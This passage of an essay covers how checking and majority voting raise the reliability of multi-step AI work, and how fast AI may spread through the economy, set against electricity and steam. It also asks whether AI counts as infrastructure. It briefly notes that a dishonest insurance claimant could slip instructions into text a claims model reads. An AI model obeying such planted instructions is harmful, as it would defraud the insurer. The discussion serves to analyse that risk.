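### Gauging between the steps

The 37 per cent figure assumes that nobody checks the work until the job is over. Suppose instead that a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and never rejects good work, and that any step that fails the check is redone. About one step in a thousand then ends up wrong instead of one in a hundred, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

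Checking after every step wastes less work than checking only at the end. With a single perfect inspection at the end, workers would have to do the whole job 2.7 times on average, or about 273 steps, to get one good result. With a perfect check after every step, they would need about 101 steps. Armory inspectors gauged each part before assembly for much the same reason.

If no gauge exists, several attempts at the same step can be checked against one another. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by *k* votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the winner is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the probability that a single attempt is right. The last two rows below apply this formula to a job of 100 steps.

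| Method | Chance that each step is right | Chance that the job is right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at 99% | 99% | 37% | 100 |
| One attempt at 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 100 |
| 99%, with a check that catches nine errors in ten | 99.9% | 90% | 101, plus checks |
| 99%, voting until one answer leads by two | 99.99% | 99% | 204 |
| 99%, voting until one answer leads by three | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 306 |

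Doubling the work therefore raises the success rate from 37 to 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues tried the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a small, cheap model, required a lead of three votes, and made every move correctly. They also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion.

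The puzzle is much tidier than an insurance claim, because each move has one right answer and the researchers gave the model the strategy. Voting also helps only if the model is right more often than not. If it misreads a particular exclusion clause 60 per cent of the time, voting until one answer leads by three cuts its chance of being right from 40 per cent to about 23 per cent, because the extra votes tend to repeat the same mistake.

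This is a real danger because language models often repeat their mistakes. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that when models tried the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of cases.

Software developers have reached a similar conclusion about inspection. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes "dark" software factories, in which AI agents write and release code that no person has read. Osmani argues that the speed of checking limits such a factory, because code is easy to generate. An agent can safely run unattended only when checking its work is quick, inexpensive and hard to cheat. One developer who ran a dark factory for about four months found that the tests could keep passing while the code became harder to understand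 and repair.

Under Osmani's rule, a program could check the sum paid on a claim, but a person would examine the cause of a fire. The test results support this division. All six models were least accurate on event and causation, at 70 to 76 per cent, while the human experts were most accurate there, at 98 per cent. Checking only the final payment would miss some of these errors, because the payment is zero whether the insurer refuses a claim for the right reason or the wrong one.

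### A machine that takes instructions

A milling machine repeats one operation within a known tolerance. As the cutter wears, the parts drift slowly out of size, so the first errors are small, and a gauge shows when to replace the cutter. An AI system that processes insurance claims can make large, sudden errors. If it misreads one exclusion, it can pay nothing on a claim that should be paid in full.

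Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used methods from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability in 15 models. They tested whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail and limits the damage when it does. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology, both worked on the paper, which documents one of the clearest differences between AI and an ordinary machine.

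A language model's output is variable, but the model is much easier to redirect than Hall's machines, which needed new tooling for every new cut. In the insurance test, the researchers switched all six models from a car crash to a cancer diagnosis by giving them different text. But a model may not do the new task as well as the old one. Kimi K2.6 made the right payment decision on 87 per cent of car claims and only 70 per cent of medical ones.

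A change in wording can also redirect a model by accident. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. In an insurance office, the model reads some text written by claimants, and a dishonest claimant could try to slip in an instruction. A milling machine doesn't read what customers write, so they can't use this method to defraud a factory.

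### Toasters and rabbit moulds

Katja Grace (2020), a researcher on the future of AI, offers a better reason to doubt that automation requires machine intelligence. In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, she points out that people have often replaced thinking with devices that do not think. Someone toasting bread over a fire watches its colour and moves it as needed, whereas a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source. Similarly, a rabbit-shaped mould can replace a skilled carver in making a chocolate rabbit, but nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence.

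Grace's explanation is economic. People start with flexible intelligence because it is useful for almost everything. If the same problem keeps coming up, it becomes worth paying for an inflexible tool that suits that problem exactly. Hall's fixtures and gauges are good examples of such tools.

An insurer, like a manufacturer, can remove the need for judgement by designing its product around a machine. For example, it could sell a policy that pays a fixed sum whenever a flight lands more than three hours late. A simple program could then compare the scheduled and actual arrival times and send the money, without reading a letter or deciding who was to blame.

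A language model can work on the letter as it stands, without the claimant filling in a standard form or the insurer redesigning the policy. It therefore takes over some of the flexible work that Grace's devices avoided. For this comparison, the model's ability to handle varied inputs matters more than whether it is thinking. Grace was right about past automation, but a machine that automates mental work no longer has to be as rigid as a toaster.

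But her economic point may still apply. An insurer that receives the same simple claim thousands of times could use a model to write an ordinary program that handles it, then stop using the model for those claims. Flexible AI could end up writing many such programs, which would serve the same purpose as moulds in manufacturing. Osmani quotes a developer who observed that most so-called agents are "mostly deterministic code" with a few calls to a language model.

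### Is AI closer to language than to steam?

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, think the precedents for AI are writing and printing, not industrial machinery. Writing let people store knowledge outside their heads, printing let them copy it cheaply, and AI now helps them analyse it and produce more. They express output from mental work as *P* = *A* *C*^α *K*^β *E*^γ, where *C* is human cognitive capacity, *K* is accessible knowledge, *E* is effort and *A* is a constant. Writing and printing increase *K*. AI multiplies *C* and *E* by factors η_C and η_E, which multiplies output by η_C^α η_E^γ. They call the increase a revolution if it passes some threshold.

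The equation is weak evidence for Fang and colleagues' view, because it comes without values for the multipliers or the threshold, and an economist could write a similar one for steam, with a multiplier on muscular effort. The documents in a claims department are better evidence. The policy, the claimant's letter and the manager's instructions are all written in language, so one model can work on all of them. But writing is an imperfect precedent for AI, as Fang and colleagues recognise, because it only stores what people have thought and can't itself do work such as settling a claim.

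People can easily find a precedent for almost any view of AI. In a single paper, Makrehchi compares it with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the personal computer, and has sensible reasons each time. An analogy can suggest what to look for without proving that the same thing will happen again.

The manufacturing analogy suggests two hypotheses an insurer could test. If checking limits output, reviewers' hours per claim should stop falling even as models get cheaper. In *The rise of industrial software*, Loy (2025) expects cheap production to bring a flood of low-quality, disposable programs, as industrial farming brought junk food. Insurers might similarly see a flood of small claims that were once not worth the time to file. Both predictions could fail, for instance if models became good at checking causation or if insurers raised deductibles.

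## Why might AI take decades to change the economy?

An insurer that gives its adjusters a language model and changes nothing else will probably do the same work a little faster. Many factory owners did much the same when they first bought electric motors, and gained little for years. The case for expecting slow effects from AI rests largely on the changes those owners had to make before they benefited much from electricity.

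### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990 the Stanford economic historian Paul David used steam-powered factories to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. These factories ran all their machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to HNN's summary of David's argument.

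Few people were using electricity at the turn of the twentieth century. Only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An online summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, puts the motors' share at half by about 1920, when the gains in productivity began. That was about forty years after the first power stations opened.

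Even owners who bought motors often gained little at first. As Ding explains in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), they replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. They could then place machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But abandoning a sound old building was expensive, which David thought held many owners back.

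Electric motors took nearly twenty years to supply 5 per cent of factory power, but only about twenty more to supply half. At the average rate of the first eighteen years, they would not have reached half until after 2060. A slow start is therefore weak evidence of how fast any technology will spread later.

David thought computer users in 1990 were about as far along as factory owners had been in 1900, since the memory chip and the microprocessor dated from 1969 and 1970. American productivity growth picked up later in the 1990s, so his comparison turned out to be a fairly good guide.

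### Steam was slower still

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 2004 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830. At that rate, steam would have raised productivity by about 0.6 per cent over thirty years. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

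Steam was delayed for a partly different reason. Early steam engines burned a lot of coal, and Crafts found that steam realised its potential in Britain only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. American factory owners in 1900 could already buy a good electric motor, but their buildings weren't suited to it.

AI could easily avoid the first kind of delay and still face the second. Language models have improved far faster than steam engines did, so few insurers will wait eighty years for a good enough model. But better models do not by themselves change an insurer's procedures, contracts or staff. According to an IMF article (2025), AI will need new kinds of organisation before people get the most out of it, as steam, electricity and computing did.

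### Spending that the statistics miss

Reorganisation also distorts the figures that economists would use to detect a gain. Suppose an insurer's 100 adjusters settle 1,000 claims a week. The insurer takes ten off claims for a year to write new procedures, test a model on old cases and train their colleagues. The other 90 settle 900 claims a week, so output per employee appears to fall by 10 per cent, although the ten are building something the company will use for years.

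The next year all 100 return to claims and settle 1,150 a week. Productivity appears to rise by 28 per cent, from 900 to 1,150, when the real improvement on the old method is 15 per cent. If the insurer had bought a machine, statisticians would have counted the purchase as investment. They do not count most retraining and redesign that way, so they understate productivity growth while firms are spending on these changes and overstate it once the changes raise output.

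The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after a line that dips and then climbs. They adjusted American figures for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level.

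Firms can also suffer a real loss that better statistics would not remove. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), citing work by McElheran and colleagues, describes a period when a firm's new technology does not suit how its managers run it. In the example above, adjusters would waste time correcting the model's mistakes under procedures written for people.

The J-curve explains why an economy might show no gain from a new technology at first, but a technology that fails would show none either. Even if the hidden investment is real, the later gains may never follow. The economist Robert Gordon argues that innovations such as electric lighting and running water were easy gains, and that fewer of these remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, concludes that current figures fit either the start of a J-curve or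 slow integration.

### Why the United States overtook Britain

Machine tools took a similar time to spread. Hall was making interchangeable rifle parts in the 1820s, but Singer and McCormick did not move decisively towards the system until around the 1880s. Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that this slow spread determined which country became the leading economic power.

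Ding disagrees with the many scholars who had explained such changes by *leading sectors*, meaning new industries that one country dominates, such as British cotton or German chemicals. One of Ding's examples in the Stanford HAI interview is a British process from the late 1700s that made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports. The process mattered for growth only from about 1815, once it had encouraged precision machining and the wider use of iron machinery.

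Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, even though scientists in Britain, France and Germany were ahead and engineers there built very sophisticated machine tools. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding attributes the American advantage to the adoption of interchangeable parts, which better machine tools had made possible. Americans invented some important machines, including Blanchard's lathe, so Ding's claim is best read to mean that they did not lead in invention. The Portsmouth block machinery, which other British manufacturers largely ignored, fits this account well.

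Ding attributes the difference to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers. Germany produced plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 funded universities to teach the "mechanical arts". By Ding's count, the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many trained engineers. Private bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia also connected people across industries and helped spread common standards. In a passage from the book read out in the EIG interview, Ding writes that ordinary engineers matter more than heroic inventors.

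Japan is a harder test because Ding's theory and the older one predict different results. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Instead, its economy stalled in the 1990s. Ding told ChinaTalk that Japan had trained too few software engineers and fallen behind in using computers across the economy, though he grants that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

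Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), reviewing Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, find its history persuasive but question how much it can predict. Drezner objects that general-purpose technologies are easy to identify afterwards. Ding admits the difficulty and often mentions nanotechnology, which an American official said in 2003 had nearly biblical potential and which few people now discuss. But he offers one early sign that AI may be general-purpose, which is that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a wider range of technical fields than patents citing biotechnology.

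Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics, including who loses when a technology spreads. Ding himself told ECIPE (2025) that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. It is about how technology contributed, if technology was the driving force.

### Four decades from when?

In January 2022 Ding suggested that AI might not affect national productivity growth "until after four decades", if it behaved like earlier general-purpose technologies. He dated the major advances in deep learning, the method behind today's language models, to the 2010s, which would put the effect in the 2050s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put it in the 2060s.

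Ding proposes measuring from the year in which 1 per cent of an early-adopting industry uses the technology to the year in which the median industry reaches 50 per cent. This avoids choosing a famous invention as the starting point. He says studies of this kind have found slightly shorter times for newer technologies, but still several decades.

This measure still depends on what counts as use. A factory with one electric lamp in the office could count as having adopted electricity even if all its machines ran on steam. David's figure of less than 5 per cent for 1899 is much more informative, because it measures the share of power that electric motors supplied. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of work that people do with it or hand over to it.

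Ding's estimate of four decades is also based on only a few technologies, and the theory was built to explain which country gains most, which hardly depends on the exact speed. In the ChinaTalk interview, first recorded in 2023, the co-host Teddy Collins pointed out that copying software costs almost nothing, so a few people at a few companies might reach nearly everyone. Ding conceded that his prediction might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". By December 2024 he again expected several decades, because people would still have to deploy AI systems, monitor them and reorganise around them.

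### From a language model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Ding's work but say more about where the time goes. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025 separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides the last stage in two and lists what slows each one:

| Stage | Example | How to track it | What slows it |
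|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable models can be unreliable, and some lessons come only from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

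Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, at the invention stage, more research may not mean faster progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, yet one neural-network design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to gain recognition in fields with more papers.

Self-driving cars illustrate the second stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. A self-driving car also improves with practice, but its developers can't let it crash a million times to learn what to avoid. They had to make it safe enough for slightly harder roads, collect data there and repeat. The whole process took more than two decades.

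The risk of harm also slows adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including predictions of insurance risk. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

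For the last stage, Narayanan returns to the example of the electric factory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the modern example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An airline can't fix this by buying better software for its own office.

The September 2025 guide reduces the argument to the claim that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, so most of the limits on its effects lie outside the AI. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on how fast models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against their argument. They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or another outside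 constraint holds up the rest.

They hold the same position in their 2026 posts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (21 May), they report that Derek Thompson accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but rejects their view of its risks. They add that the argument about speed has a limit, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI.

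The next day Narayanan and Kapoor, with three colleagues, examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, but the group still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor need not shorten their timetable in response, because a hospital would still have to be persuaded to run on an operating system that agents had written.

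### How fast is adoption already?

The most detailed published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital has to approve a sepsis tool, pay for it and connect it to patient records, whereas a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. They cite one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

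In their view, this is possible because AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that it fits into existing work with almost no preparation. A lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal. By contrast, a factory worker could not bring in an electric motor and simply connect it to a steam-driven lathe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people may be able to use a new feature on the day it appears, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing their notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year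 before.

The 12 per cent figure and Alexander's 76 per cent are hard to reconcile, and probably come from asking different doctors different questions. Neither figure measures what happened to the patients or how many more patients a doctor could see.

Both sides also discuss a finding from August 2024 that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive. AI's share of working hours is close to the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899, and motors needed only about two more decades to supply half. But we can't predict from this similarity how soon AI will be used for half of working hours.

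Alexander and colleagues reply that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The objection is fair, because a model that does an adjuster's hour of work in one minute will account for a tiny share of working time even as it takes over the job. But shoppers' few minutes were enough to change retailing only because Amazon had built warehouses and delivery networks, on which people spend a great many hours.

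The two sides also compare AI with different past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens objects to comparing AI with the personal computer and prefers social media, search and the smartphone, which took off within years. The post adds that a survey of adults misses businesses that build AI into their own software, which may account for the heaviest use. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media is a misleading comparison for early growth, because a social network is of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas a chatbot is useful on the first day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later that number had apparently only doubled.

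More recent evidence from companies supports the distinction between using AI and reorganising around it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' ChatGPT use, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment" and that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody has to rewire an office to use a chatbot. They think instant delivery has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because people must decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it. How much time instant delivery saves depends on how much of the delay with older technologies came from delivering and installing them. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to spread, 10 to reach firms and 30 for firms to reorganise around it. Cutting the first 10 years to one still leaves 31.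 If AI also halved the time needed to reorganise, the total would fall to 16.

The more important disagreement is over whether AI can help organisations adopt it. People who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. Part of this is already plausible for an insurer. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign a factory, an agent could read the insurer's old procedures, write the software that connects a model to the claims records, test it on past cases and answer the staff's questions.

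But an agent can't decide who is liable when it wrongly refuses a claim. Regulators may want months of evidence, and adjusters who expect to lose their jobs may not cooperate. In the ChinaTalk interview, the host Jordan Schneider quotes the historian Elting Morison on ironworkers who faced the change to steel in 1857. The new process threatened the customs and ranks their security depended on, so they saw it more as a siege weapon than a tool. Ding replied that a general-purpose technology causes the same trouble in every industry that uses it.

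A piece from Citadel Securities, quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), warns against assuming that AI will spread at an accelerating rate because it can help to improve itself. Where institutions are reluctant to adopt AI, new firms can take their customers, which the title calls "Schumpeterian displacement". An insurer founded this year has no old procedures to replace, just as the owner of a new factory in 1920 had no steam shafts to remove.

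Alexander's aggressive adopters would then affect everyone else through competition. If firms that produce a tenth of the economy's output doubled their productivity, total output would rise by about 10 per cent, and slower firms would have to copy them or shrink. Yet customers don't always choose the more modern producer, as Singer's success with hand-filed sewing machines showed. A new insurer would also need a licence, capital and customers who trusted it to pay.

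Even if Alexander and colleagues are wrong about much of this, their main forecast could still hold, because it depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they can use AI to build far more capable AI, Alexander and colleagues expect that more capable AI to help overcome the remaining barriers, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. They accept that factories and robots would take longer.

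They also dispute that learning from the real world must be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may only show how inefficiently AI learned from its experience. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the normal-technology essay, raises the opposite possibility in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far fewer trials on real patients or policyholders, but it would still have to wait for the results, and some insurance claims take years to settle.

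Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to remove these outside limits, but they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would remove much of the work of building products and learning to use them, but the insurer would still have to decide which claims the assistant could settle alone.

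## Is AI infrastructure?

Factory owners eventually came to buy electricity from a power company and seldom thought about it. The people who sell AI expect it to go the same way. On 10 March 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, called AI "essential infrastructure" in his essay *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*. The next day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a conference held by the investment firm BlackRock that intelligence would become a utility and that people would "buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*.

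Economists have never agreed on a definition of infrastructure, so the word is easy to use loosely. But a legal scholar and a pair of ethnographers have each proposed a test precise enough to apply to AI.

### Lakes, roads and milling

The legal scholar is Brett Frischmann. In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005), he defines infrastructure by how people use it, whatever it is made of and whoever owns it. A resource qualifies if it meets three conditions:

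1. Many people can use it at once without leaving less for each other.
2. People want it mainly for what they can produce with it.
3. It goes into a wide range of goods and services, including some that nobody buys or sells.

Economists call a resource *nonrival* if one person's use takes nothing from anyone else's. Ideas are nonrival, unlike apples. A road is somewhere in between, because an extra car slows other drivers down only when traffic is heavy. Frischmann calls such resources "partially (non)rival". Yochai Benkler, reviewing Frischmann's later book, thought this term might confuse more than it helped, because a road is not scarce much of the time. Either way, a road can meet the first condition even though it is sometimes congested.

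A resource can meet the second condition even if people get some enjoyment from using it directly. Frischmann likes driving with the windows down and music playing, but most of a road's value comes from the work, trade and visits it makes possible. By the same reasoning, he counts lakes, ideas and the internet as infrastructure.

He also counts milling and the assembly line, because many manufacturers can use these processes to make different goods. This applies only to the methods, since nobody else can use a milling machine while one worker is cutting a lock plate on it. Gunmakers, sewing-machine makers and bicycle makers could all use what the armories had learned about milling. So one can consistently compare AI with precision manufacturing and also call it infrastructure, as long as the comparison is with the methods.

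The ethnographers Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder developed their test for infrastructure by studying a system that failed. The Worm Community System was software meant to link about 1,400 biologists, in some 120 laboratories, who studied a tiny worm. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked it, but most had not signed on, and many were using the new World Wide Web instead. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), they conclude that a system becomes infrastructure only through people's habits of working with it.

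They list eight signs that this has happened. The system sits inside other structures, supports each task without anyone setting it up again, and reaches beyond a single place or event. Newcomers learn to take it for granted. Like a keyboard layout, it both shapes people's habits and is shaped by them. It follows common standards, and it builds on what was there before, as optical fibres run along old railway lines. People notice it when it breaks.

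Star and Ruhleder therefore ask when something is infrastructure rather than what is infrastructure. Water pipes are infrastructure to a cook, who uses them to make dinner, but not to a plumber, whose job is to work on them.

### Huang's five layers

Huang divides AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He calls the whole stack infrastructure, but he also uses the word as the name of one layer, the data centres with their land, cooling and networks. Power and rented data centres meet Frischmann's conditions for infrastructure and most of Star and Ruhleder's. Models meet Frischmann's conditions more easily than Star and Ruhleder's. Chips and most applications fail at least one of Frischmann's conditions.

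| Layer | Can many people use it at once? | Do people want it for what they can make? | Does it have many uses? | Do people take it for granted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, until the grid is full | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Chips | No, each has one owner | Yes | Yes | Users do, buyers don't |
| Data centres | Yes, if the owner rents them out | Yes | Yes | Users do, neighbours don't |
| Models | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not yet |
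| Applications | Some | Mostly | Few | Some |

The power grid is clearly infrastructure, and AI is making it more crowded. Data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts per site, and their demand can swing rapidly, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Frischmann notes that society can deal with a crowded motorway by building enough road for everyone, letting everyone sit in traffic, or keeping big lorries off at rush hour so that other drivers can move freely. The same options apply to the grid, with data centres in place of the lorries.

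Chips are more like milling machines, because a processor that Microsoft has bought is not available to Amazon. Many manufacturers could use a chip's design at once, since the design is knowledge, but NVIDIA does not want them to.

A data centre can serve thousands of customers at once if its owner rents it out, but one built purely to train a company's own models serves only that company. Each request costs something in electricity, but this doesn't count against sharing in Frischmann's scheme. He separates the cost of serving one more user from any harm that user does to the others, and the harm is what matters until the data centre is full.

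Star and Ruhleder's point about cooks and plumbers applies here too. A programmer in another city may think about the data centre only when it goes down, while people who live beside it are aware of it even when it works. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people protested against data centres, among other things, outside a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina in September 2026.

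Models come closest to being purely shareable. A trained model is a file of numbers, and copying it takes nothing from the original. Huang says that most of the world's models are free. A company can also keep its model private and charge for access, but the model is still shareable, because Frischmann treats the ability to exclude people as a separate property. People use models for programming, research, translation and much else. Some use them mainly for company or amusement, as some people drive for fun.

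It is harder to say that people take models for granted. An insurance adjuster can switch on a lamp without checking the electricity, but still has to check how a model has read a policy. Everyone notices when a model's server goes down, but if the model misreads an exclusion clause, the letter refusing the claim looks just like a correct one. Such hidden errors don't disqualify models as infrastructure, since water can also be unsafe without looking or tasting odd. But water companies test their supply for that reason, which lets their customers take it for granted.

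Applications such as legal assistants, drug discovery platforms and self-driving cars are at the top of Huang's stack. A legal assistant serves mostly one profession, and a car carries one group of passengers at a time. Huang describes this layer as the one "where economic value is created", and Frischmann would describe the things people make with infrastructure in the same way. Some applications could still count as infrastructure. For example, a fleet of self-driving taxis would have as good a claim as a bus network if a whole city came to depend on it.

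### Three trillion dollars of promises

Companies are spending as if they were building infrastructure. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier.

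That total is only a rough measure of commitments to AI infrastructure. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count, splits it into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion or more is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which Meta will pay over as long as 30 years. The total also includes things that have little to do with data centres, such as consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but it leaves out existing leases and debt.

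In July, Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the amount already spent above $1 trillion and expected a further $745 billion in 2026. Huang had written in March that the world was only "a few hundred billion dollars into it", so they were presumably counting different things.

The spending has already strained some very profitable companies. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on operations and investment than they bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028. Until then, it hopes suppliers and customers will provide some of the money.

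None of this proves that AI is infrastructure, because people can spend a lot on something that never becomes part of everyday work. Some of the money also goes to chips, which a data centre's owner will have to replace several times during a 30-year lease, while roads, power lines and the shell of the data centre can last for decades.

### Who pays, and who sets the rules?

Calling AI infrastructure also helps the people who build it ask for public support. Frischmann notes broad agreement that markets alone will supply infrastructure badly and that government has some part to play. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she expected a federal "backstop" to guarantee the financing of its data centres, and Altman said he thought the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort". Both later backed away from these remarks. Gizmodo also interpreted Altman's talk of utilities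 as a request for public support, because governments subsidise utilities. That is a bit of a stretch, since many utilities are private companies funded by their customers' bills.

At the G20 meeting, Huang told ministers to treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and said that every country needed to build its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reports that Altman thought countries had to use AI but could rent capacity abroad. Each position suits the speaker's company, because NVIDIA sells the chips that fill data centres, while OpenAI sells the use of models, which a country can buy without owning a data centre.

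The claim on electricity is more immediate. If a data centre is essential infrastructure, its owner can argue for a quick connection to the grid and for spreading the cost of new power lines over everyone's bills. If it is just a heavy user of infrastructure, its owner should pay for the extra grid capacity or use less power at peak times. Residents who have fought data centres over electricity costs seem to hold the second view, and Gizmodo reports that AI companies have started agreeing to cover those costs.

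The comparison with electricity can also work against the companies. IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026) quotes Altman telling the G20 ministers that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity a century ago. Ridyard's *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* (2026) replies that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols.

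Utility regulation has an old legal basis. Courts held that some businesses were "affected with the public interest" and had to serve all comers on fair terms. A business under this duty is a *common carrier*. Frischmann discusses two justifications for imposing it, and they have different consequences for AI:

- **Lack of competition.** The legal scholar Richard Epstein justifies the duty by the danger that one supplier will dominate. This is a weak reason to regulate models while several companies sell close substitutes. It would be a stronger one for any layer that a single firm controlled.
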